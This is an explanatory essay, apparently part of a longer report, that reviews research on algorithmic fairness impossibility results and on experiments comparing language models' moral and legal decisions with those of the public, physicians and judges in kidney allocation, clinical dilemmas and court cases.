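Gaps in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), because they typically appear whenever groups differ in their spread of risk, even if a court applies one standard to everyone. That is a good defence of the tool's arithmetic, but it assumes the measured base rates are correct. COMPAS data record arrests, and Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, as the research on policing in Seattle suggests can happen, the measured base rates are wrong, and a tool can look calibrated when it isn't.

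The theorems cover any method of prediction, so the same limits would apply to a language model if a court asked it for the same prediction as COMPAS, which is not generative.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

To calculate a false positive rate, someone must know whose cases to count and what outcome would prove the prediction wrong. Researchers could test COMPAS on defendants from one county, using arrest records. A language model might rank patients in one country and draft a parole report in another. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that this range of uses makes even a single serious measure of fairness unworkable for a general-purpose model.

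One older approach is to leave the protected trait out of the data. When married couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs replied that it did not base decisions on gender. A bank can at least delete the gender column, but a language model learns from text full of clues to people's identity. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT and Claude easily guessed personal characteristics from Reddit profiles. Removing the clues also damages the text. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If Portugal is removed, the reader loses the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

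Different uses also call for different information. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor needs it to consider whether a patient is pregnant. In 2024, Anthis and colleagues saw no reliable way to remove an association for one task and keep it for another. Combining fair systems also doesn't guarantee a fair result. A model that summarises files fairly and a model that ranks summaries fairly can together produce an unfair ranking.

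Testing has the same weakness, because a counterfactual audit covers only one measure. A model can pass it and still have very different error rates for two groups. Results can also depend on the task. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with requests about men and women who were Christian or Muslim. They counted stereotyped keywords and used 5 per cent as the level that a typical audit would flag. The model exceeded that level for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none when it wrote a human resources memo.

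Anthis and colleagues argue for a weaker kind of impossibility than the one in Kleinberg's theorem. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problem. Their argument is also about models in general. A hospital that uses a model only to rank patients in its own emergency department can specify the population and the outcome, which removes most of the added difficulty but not the older conflict between measures.

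### Relaxing, choosing or changing the base rates

The simplest reply is to stop demanding exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Many combinations of the three were then possible if base rates were less than 20 points apart. An acceptable selection existed in Taiwanese loan data however many people the lender picked, with 20.9 per cent of women and 24.2 per cent of men defaulting. The researchers found no acceptable selection in data on Ukrainian school leavers' German exams, where base rates were 27.0 per cent for rural students and 8.6 per cent for urban students.

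These results count against the claim by Anthis and colleagues that the measures conflict in practice "even to an approximation". However, Bell and colleagues used the recorded outcomes to show that an acceptable selection exists, so their results don't show that a lender could find it before anyone has defaulted. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) offers a practical method that adjusts a tool's decisions to keep violations of three measures small, and reports little loss of performance.

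More accurate predictions help as well. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, add up a score's miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups, suitably weighted. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, the total equals

mean squared error × (A's share of people who reoffend − A's share of people who do not)

In the court example, group A accounts for 500 of the 700 people who reoffend and 500 of the 1,300 who do not, so the second factor is about 0.33. Halving the squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. The total is a net figure, though, so violations in opposite directions can cancel out and make the decision rule look fairer than it is.

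Another reply is to choose the measure that suits the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single cut-off. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle every case, since ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the same defendants facing the same decisions.

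A company that supplies a general-purpose model often cannot know the context in which it will be used. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends disclosure and evaluation rather than prescribing fair outcomes. Suppliers would disclose who uses their models and study how development choices affect fairness, while organisations that deploy the models would test them in their own setting. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends stating in advance what kind of unfairness is being measured, on what scale, in which outputs and for which population.

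Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that choosing between measures does not address the cause of the conflict. A perfectly accurate tool would satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures, yet it would still detain a larger share of Black defendants if past and present discrimination had left them more likely to reoffend. Green would reduce the inequalities that produce different base rates, and also make the decisions less harmful, for example by relying less on detention before trial. Changing base rates could take decades, and judges must decide bail under current ones in the meantime. Courts could reduce detention much sooner, which would make the remaining errors less harmful but would not equalize error rates between groups.

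An instruction to "align the model with fairness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a measure, the people it covers and how much deviation is acceptable. In the court example, it could mean that a high-risk label should be right 70 per cent of the time for both groups, or that everyone who would not reoffend should have the same chance of being wrongly detained. A developer given only that instruction will make the choice for the court, perhaps without noticing.

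## Experiments: models' moral choices compared with the public's

In theory, a model that learns from raters who split 60 to 40 can side with the majority almost every time. Researchers have tested this by giving models dilemmas that the public had already answered. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave eight models cases in which two patients need the one available kidney. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

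### Age, drinking and dependents

The first experiment had 14 pairs of patients, who could differ in age (18 to 90), alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (none to two) and number of dependents (none to two). In the nine pairs that differed in only one of these, the models mostly agreed with the public in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more, but disagreed with the public when age or drinking also differed.

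The models also disagreed with each other. One choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in 97 per cent of its answers.

A second experiment combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems and skin cancer in remission). That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, which 289 people had judged in an earlier study. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, though they might still pick an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. Most of the models gave drinking more weight than age. Both DeepSeek models put age first, and did so more rigidly than people. The table shows how often each patient won, as a percentage of that patient's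 contests, with two of the models:

| Patient | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 100 | 100 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 74 | 81 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 72 | 47 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 57 | 72 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 43 | 31 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 29 | 53 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 22 | 16 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 1 | 0 |

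DeepSeek-R1 favoured a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to lexicographic ordering, in which one feature decides the choice and the others count only when there is a tie on that feature. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used drinking as the deciding feature, always choosing the rare drinker over the heavy one.

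These priorities depended partly on the format of the test. Each model could see its earlier answers, as a person filling in a questionnaire can. When the researchers removed that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to putting age ahead of drinking. The main result would therefore mislead a hospital about which patients GPT-4o favours when it sees a single case.

### Declining to choose

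In the 14-pair experiment, 17.3 per cent of the public's answers went against the majority. Among the models, the share ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.3 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This difference fits the prediction about preference training, although the experiment did not isolate training as the cause.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it compares a crowd of people with one model answering many times. A crowd can split 83 to 17 even if every member is certain. But the repeated kidney surveys by Keswani and colleagues showed that individuals do waver. A further test let each respondent express doubt directly by choosing to flip a coin.

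People used the coin in all sorts of cases, but the models used it in very few. Of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. When the researchers replaced the coin with other options, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", the models rarely chose those either.

It's not obvious that a model should copy human indecision. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University news article, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people flip coins "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". A transplant committee should not want a model to imitate that reluctance. But someone who flips a coin because two patients have equally good claims is treating them fairly, and the survey data do not distinguish the two motives.

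Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train models to predict the public's choices. They trained four small open models on the first 30 answers from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's last ten. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training on only 3,960 answers raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B from 58 to 77 per cent. When the options also included a coin flip, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent.

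A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases with a series of questions, reached 78 and 64 per cent on the same data. The language model had therefore learned about as much from these answers as any competent statistical method could. The models probably could not have reached perfect accuracy, because they had the patients' details but no information about the person choosing.

After training, the models flipped coins much more often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. A developer who checked only the overall rate of indecision could wrongly think the problem was solved.

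### Blame and its consequences

Newer models readily choose to allocate a kidney by chance when the patients differ only in how they behaved. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven were run both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers, giving 19 configurations.

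In their cases, patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. The questions follow a chain from B's behaviour to the illness to B losing out on the kidney. In one version, B might have continued the habit after diagnosis. In the other, B has stopped, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as A. Respondents to this second version decide who gets the kidney. The human figures come from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

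| Average answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| B is responsible for the illness (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding by B's behaviour would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |

The models agreed with people about responsibility for the behaviour, and the configurations with extended reasoning also matched people on the next two questions. But the models and people disagreed about what should follow. Given the choice, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to patient A, while the models chose at random in 82.6 per cent of their answers. Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment-consequence gap. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout gave A the kidney almost every time, and GPT-5.4-mini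 gave it to B, the patient with the unhealthy history, in about a fifth of its answers.

Extended reasoning did not bring the models closer to the public's decision. In the seven models tested with and without it, random choices rose from 81.5 to 88.0 per cent when reasoning was switched on. The researchers examined the written reasoning of five configurations. Of 279 answers that rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, 97 per cent mentioned B's responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. This is some evidence that the models connected the two questions, but stated reasons can be unreliable, and for the two GPT models the researchers had only explanations written on request.

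Models rejected random choice in the first study but favoured it in the second, a contrast Hosseini and colleagues attribute to differences between the cases. Patients in the first study differed in age, dependents and health, which many people accept as grounds for a decision. In the second, they differed only in past conduct, which was described as having no medical effect. Heavy drinking may have counted against patients in the first study because it suggested a worse outcome after surgery. The wording of the option made less difference. When the researchers tested five of the models with "flip a coin" in place of "decide randomly", the models still chose it 73.5 per cent of the time. However, only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies, so changes in how developers train models could also explain some of the contrast.

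The format affected this result too. When the models saw each question alone, without earlier cases or answers, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent. The gap remained, but answering many similar questions in a row had made it larger.

A second disagreement was over how much patient B's knowledge mattered. People gave nearly the same answers whether B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure or could not have known. The models' average rating of B's responsibility for the illness fell from 5.07 to 2.08 on the seven-point scale when B could not have known. Their ratings were about as low when someone had wrongly told B that the habit was safe. On most accounts of responsibility, what a person could have known matters to some degree, so it is hard to see why the models should move towards the public's view here.

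### Equal shares

Fairness can also mean dividing goods well among people who want different things. Hosseini and Khanna (*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

One of Hosseini and Khanna's own examples shows how standards of fairness can conflict. Two people value three objects as follows:

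| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If the first person gets object 3 and the second gets object 1, each has something worth 35 to them. This division is equal, or *equitable*, but the first person would rather have object 1. If the first person gets object 1 and the second gets object 2, they have 45 and 40. This is slightly unequal but *envy-free*, because neither would swap. Giving the second person object 3 as well makes the worse-off person as well off as possible, with values of 45 and 65. The largest total, 120, comes from giving objects 1 and 3 to the first person and object 2 to the second.

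People in the 2007 study often chose equal divisions, and the models seldom did. In one problem with a single perfectly equal solution, 32.6 per cent of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models more often gave envy-free or efficient divisions, where efficient means that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

The models also used money poorly. In another problem, three people could each receive one object, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them respectively, and there were 5 units of money to hand out. Giving all the money to the second person makes everyone's share worth 45. Of the human respondents, 55.1 per cent found this answer. It made up 8 per cent of GPT-4o's responses, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

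A lack of skill may explain much of this. When the researchers supplied a list of finished divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time on every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 per cent of the time on all but one. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it. The models' explanations described handing out objects one at a time to whoever valued them most, and sometimes contained errors in comparing numbers. For GPT-4o and Claude, the first test seems to have measured the ability to do arithmetic and search for possible divisions as much as values. Later models are far better at both tasks, so these results may be a poor guide to how they would divide things.

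The public's answers also have a weakness. In the two-person example, the equal division gives each person 35, while another would give them 45 and 40. In nine of the ten original problems, the most equal division was inefficient in this way or left something undistributed that someone wanted. A person might accept that loss for the sake of equality, but a model that avoids it is not obviously less fair.

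### Comparison with doctors who disagree

Medical professionals are a more demanding comparison than the public, and they often disagree about ethics. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each reviewed by two physicians, and gave them to 12 models and a panel of US physicians. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable recommendations, which favour different principles from the four that dominate medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's own decision), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In a case about a psychiatric hold, for example, beneficence and nonmaleficence support one recommendation, while autonomy and justice support the other.

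The models gave almost the same recommendation every time they saw a case, even when the physicians were sharply divided. Their explanations were more balanced, mentioning on average 86 per cent of the principles at stake, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose and let ten models decline, about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one option, so the instruction had not caused the models' firmness.

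Chandak and colleagues estimated the weight given to each principle from each set of 50 choices. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' combined profile than 95 per cent of individual physicians were. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large came closest. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent of the total weight, compared with 43.7 per cent for the physicians, so a clinic's choice of model could matter to a patient who wanted to refuse treatment.

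The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall distances because they depend on someone's judgement of which principles each recommendation serves. When other physicians relabelled the recommendations, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, though the models nearest to the physicians and those furthest away mostly kept their places. The physicians compared with the models were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, so their profile may not represent American doctors in general, let alone doctors elsewhere.

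Most of the models resembled a physician with firm opinions, and as a group they varied about as much as the physicians did. A patient gains nothing from that variety if every local clinic uses the same model, because a second opinion will probably match the first. Chandak and colleagues discuss consulting several models, but point out that choosing the models and counting their votes would also involve value judgements.

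### Details that should not matter

If a model's moral priorities are real, they should stay the same when a dilemma changes in morally unimportant ways. Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences in their dilemmas that carried ethical weight, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of the words. Three leading models changed their recommendation less than 9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 3 per cent when they were given the original text again. The figure rose to 23 per cent when the researchers reversed the ethical content, so the models were responding more to meaning than to phrasing. The recommendation stayed the same in the other 77 per cent of cases, which may be reasonable where other facts still supported it, but could also mean that a model gave the altered facts little weight.

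Smaller models did worse when researchers added emotional material. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) builds on experiments on people, some of which found that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes people less so. The researchers collected 60 short texts and pictures, such as a pleasant picnic, a blank wall or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions from existing tests. They tried the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

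In dilemmas with no clear answer, the texts shifted the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts cut the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by about 30 points. Emotionally neutral texts also lowered that probability, so at most 9 points of the drop can be attributed to the unpleasantness. Emotion clearly affected Gemma 3 4B. Unpleasant texts raised its probability of calling an everyday action wrong by 48 points compared with no text, and by 53 points compared with neutral text.

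GPT-4.1 shifted less than the small models, so the worst figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The measurements also differ from those in the clinical study. A 15-point shift in probability changes the final answer only if the model was already near the dividing line. However, when Shaw and colleagues told the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances, this did not consistently help, and it made the effect larger in two of them. Hospital notes and witness statements are full of distressing details, and a simple instruction will not separate the relevant ones from the irrelevant.

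Grammar can also affect a model's moral judgements. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) made 26 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", changing the pronoun, the number of people or their gender. Nine models labelled every version fair or unfair. The most accurate, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was right 76 per cent of the time. It was 19.6 per cent more likely to call a sentence fair when the subject was one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9 per cent more likely to call it unfair when the sentence addressed several men as "you".

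Some of that may come from the way the researchers marked gender. They inserted phrases such as "as a man", and "You, as men, deserve a raise" can sound like a claim that men deserve raises because they are men, which a model could reasonably call unfair. Grammatical person had a smaller effect. Across all versions, Grok's accuracy was 3 points lower for sentences in the second person than for those in the first. The version with a plain singular "you" was among those it judged best, so the loss came from the plural and gender-marked versions.

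The wording of a question can reverse a model's advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model might answer "no" both when a doctor asks "Should I switch off the ventilator?" and when the doctor asks "Should I keep it on?" The order of the options can also change the answer. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36 per cent of the kidney cases.

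### Moral advice and majority opinion

Hosseini and colleagues cite research by Aharoni, Howe, Dillion and others in which people rated models' advice on real-life dilemmas as better than that of professionals. Howe's team compared ChatGPT with advice columnists, and Dillion's compared a model with an expert ethicist. The models did well at a task that millions of people give them. Someone wondering whether to report a friend's theft, for example, may benefit from a clear, patient answer that raises something they had missed.

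High ratings are weaker evidence that the advice is right, because preference training aims for them. People rating advice about someone else's dilemma also never learn how it turned out. Skill at giving advice doesn't carry over to allocation either. The clinical models described both sides of a dilemma well but recommended the same side every time.

Most of these studies treat a model's disagreement with the public as misalignment, or at least as a warning. There is a case for this, because a health service that allocates donated organs needs the public's trust, and a company has no mandate to replace the public's priorities with its own. Comparing a model's choices with a survey can also reveal preferences that are hard to justify under any ethical theory, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to favour patients with fewer dependents.

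But a careful person might reject some of the majority views in the surveys. Most respondents would deny a kidney to a former smoker with the same prospects as the other patient, and they blamed patients who could not have known the risk almost as much as those who knew. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus in favour of allocating by past behaviour, and that their human samples were mostly Western and educated. When a model and a majority disagree, it is useful to compare the reasons for each side. Equal treatment is a serious reason for a model not to penalise past smoking, but no reason supports its preference for whichever patient comes first in the prompt.

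Hypothetical choices let a researcher change one feature and hold everything else fixed, which real hospital records never allow. A few cases are enough to disprove a claim that a model is consistent, or that it ignores a patient's drinking. Hypothetical choices are much less useful for predicting how often a model would favour one patient over another in practice. Real patients have long records instead of three listed features, and the clinician can ask for another test, talk to the family or look for a third option. Hosseini and Khanna also want real-world checks on people's choices, because people in a laboratory may not choose as they would if someone's life depended on it.

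A kidney vignette lists the patient's number of drinks next to their age. In a real file, that fact might appear only once, in a nurse's note from four years ago, and the model may be summarising the file rather than choosing between patients. None of these experiments measured how much weight a model would give that note.

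## Experiments: models compared with judges on the same cases

Judges decide cases from long files of briefs, statutes and earlier rulings, so giving a model the same file is closer to real work than asking it to choose between two briefly described patients. Legal scholars had already tested US federal judges with such files, changing only a few details of a case. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran repeated two of these experiments with language models.

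### A war crimes appeal

The first case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes because he supported an army that attacked civilians. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 judges 55 minutes to decide the appeal. Some judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while the others received one that required it, which supported reversal.

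The researchers also replaced the general with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent.

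Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. They compared it with the judges and with 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested later. The table shows how each change to the case altered the share of decisions upholding the conviction, in percentage points, according to their linear regression:

| Change to the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
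|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports reversal, not conviction | +15 | −32 | −22 |
| Defendant is Vuković, not Horvat | +35 | +1 | −6 |

The judges' 15-point response to precedent was in the wrong direction, but with so few judges the result could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges came from one version, in which Horvat appealed and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. In the other three versions the model and the judges differed by 3, 4 and 16 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

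GPT-4o did not strictly follow precedent either. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported that result, but also in about 76 per cent of runs when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming lower courts. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model to read in full, so it worked partly from its own summaries, which may have omitted something that mattered.

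### Attempts to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, its answer was 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. They also told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The response mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but rejected it as an excuse for his crimes. Asking the model to consider remorse made no significant difference.

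The instruction about sympathy reduced the average gap between GPT-4o and the judges from 21 points to 18. The gap narrowed because GPT-4o stopped responding to precedent, not because it started responding to sympathy.

In another attempt, the researchers gave GPT-4o a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. The model sensibly predicted how each judge would rule on Horvat's appeal. It could therefore describe a less rule-bound way of judging, though it did not judge that way itself.

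Posner and Saran (2025) suggested that this tendency was "deeply embedded in its architecture", but a few failed prompts on one model are thin evidence for that. They made the suggestion in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted and they edited. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave several models trolley problems and similar dilemmas as legal decisions, according to their abstract, which Roth (2026) reproduces in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duty instead of by the best overall outcome. The later o3-mini followed it faithfully, but would not balance the two approaches when asked.

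### A car accident with two possible laws

Posner and Saran's second study used a routine case, because American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Beatrice Parker was badly injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. An earlier judge had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

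The two friends lived in one of these states and crashed in the other. In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others the judge sat in South Dakota, which has an open-ended standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the friends' home state, so the two courts should give opposite answers for the same crash. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, with details such as whether one was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

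Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on the eight versions, 25 times each. It gave the answer scored as correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52 per cent of the judges. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. GPT-5 also gave the correct answer every time when the researchers told it that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy.

The correct answer depends on the court, so a model that always prefers one kind of answer cannot get a perfect score. GPT-4.1 seems to have had such a preference. It always applied the law of the friends' home state, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. It would have scored as highly as GPT-5 on a test that used only South Dakota.

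Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92 per cent, GPT-4o in 90, o4-mini in 79, Llama 4 Maverick in 75 and Llama 4 Scout in 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick followed the Wyoming rule more reliably than the South Dakota standard. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did. GPT-4o, the model used in the war crimes study, departed from the letter of the law in some runs here, so its architecture evidently did not prevent it from doing so.

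### What the 52 per cent contains

The judges' score depends heavily on which versions of the case they received. Posner and Saran report that the place of the accident was the correct test in only 21 per cent of the judges' cases. That test is correct only under Wyoming's clear rule, so about 13 of the 61 judges must have had that rule and about 48 the open-ended standard. GPT-5's runs were split evenly between the two. If the judges' cases had also been split evenly, their score would have been about 61 per cent.

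The percentage of judges who followed the law in each version was:

| Court | Damages under the correct law | Sympathetic plaintiff | Sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Full | 100 | 75 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Capped | 33 | 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Full | 54 | 75 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Capped | 18 | 33 |

Averaged across versions, judges followed the rule about 77 per cent of the time and the standard about 45 per cent. This fits the common view that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but each Wyoming figure comes from only about three people. The difference was barely significant in the regression and not significant in a simple comparison. Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" for the common view.

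The two courts' laws also differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard favours the home state. A judge who thinks the place of the accident should decide would therefore appear to obey rules and disregard standards. According to the researchers' own summary, published by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident.

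### Bias or wisdom?

Equal treatment is the main argument for the model's way of deciding. Two people with the same injury and the same legal claim should not receive awards $500,000 apart because different judges heard their cases. The war crimes judges also never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, so Vuković's lawyers would have had nothing to challenge. Some decisions were mistakes that no theory of judging defends. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction after writing reasons that supported it, whereas GPT-4o's reasons matched its decision in all 100 runs. In the accident case, Posner and Saran suspect that some judges misread where the plaintiff lived.

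The opposing view is that some of the supposed errors were good judging. Legal realists hold that judges decide partly on moral and practical grounds, and some think the law depends on this to develop and to keep public acceptance. Alston and Lehr argue, in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), that a judge cannot avoid contested values when a case is new or the law does not clearly settle it. A model that applies every rule mechanically would miss cases where a rule has produced an injustice. In the war crimes case, experienced judges departed from precedent and students did not. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that this difference led Posner to ask in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

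The damages cap is the best example of this view. Posner and Saran found that 31 per cent of the judges applied the cap, when the law as the experiment defined it required 46 per cent to do so. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap for violating the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts in all have struck down caps on such damages. Judges who hesitated to take $500,000 from an injured woman were therefore responding to a concern that courts take seriously.

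Judicial discretion is a poor defence of the war crimes result. Remorse can justify a shorter sentence, but the judges had to decide what the prosecution must prove, and those requirements should be the same for Horvat and Vuković. Posner and Saran accept that a judge might treat later remorse as evidence of what the defendant intended during the war. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gap came from sympathy and how much from prejudice against Serbs. The judges' neglect of precedent is easier to defend, because the earlier ruling was persuasive rather than binding, so they could lawfully disagree with it.

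The accident case supports discretion more strongly, at least in South Dakota. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has a single right answer, because the legal materials allow exceptions to the law of the home state. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there, which is a reasonable way to apply a test about relationships. If that answer was lawful, some good decisions were counted as errors in calculating the 52 per cent.

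But compassion cannot explain every departure from the standard. When the standard pointed to Nebraska law and full damages, between a quarter and nearly half of the judges chose Kansas law and its cap, which left Parker with less. The written opinions seldom mentioned the cap's effect, even where a judge wanted to avoid it. The state courts that struck down caps gave their reasons in public, where other judges could test them. A judge who quietly picks the more generous state's law may reach a just result, but nobody can tell whether the choice came from wisdom or from a bias in favour of plaintiffs.

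GPT-5's perfect score also looks different under the standard, because it chose the home state in all 100 South Dakota runs and so treated an open-ended test as a fixed rule. That makes decisions predictable only if every court uses the same model. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract when they have a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent. Where the law leaves room for a choice, the model a court uses may therefore determine which legal philosophy it applies.

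In the same lecture, Posner said that if a case comes down to a coin flip, a person should do the flipping, so that others can dispute the result. Voters can influence who becomes a judge, and judges with different commitments can persuade one another over time. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for contested questions of law, but a much weaker reason to let judges decide a question based on a defendant's personality when it is irrelevant.

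### Limits for sentencing, bail and discrimination

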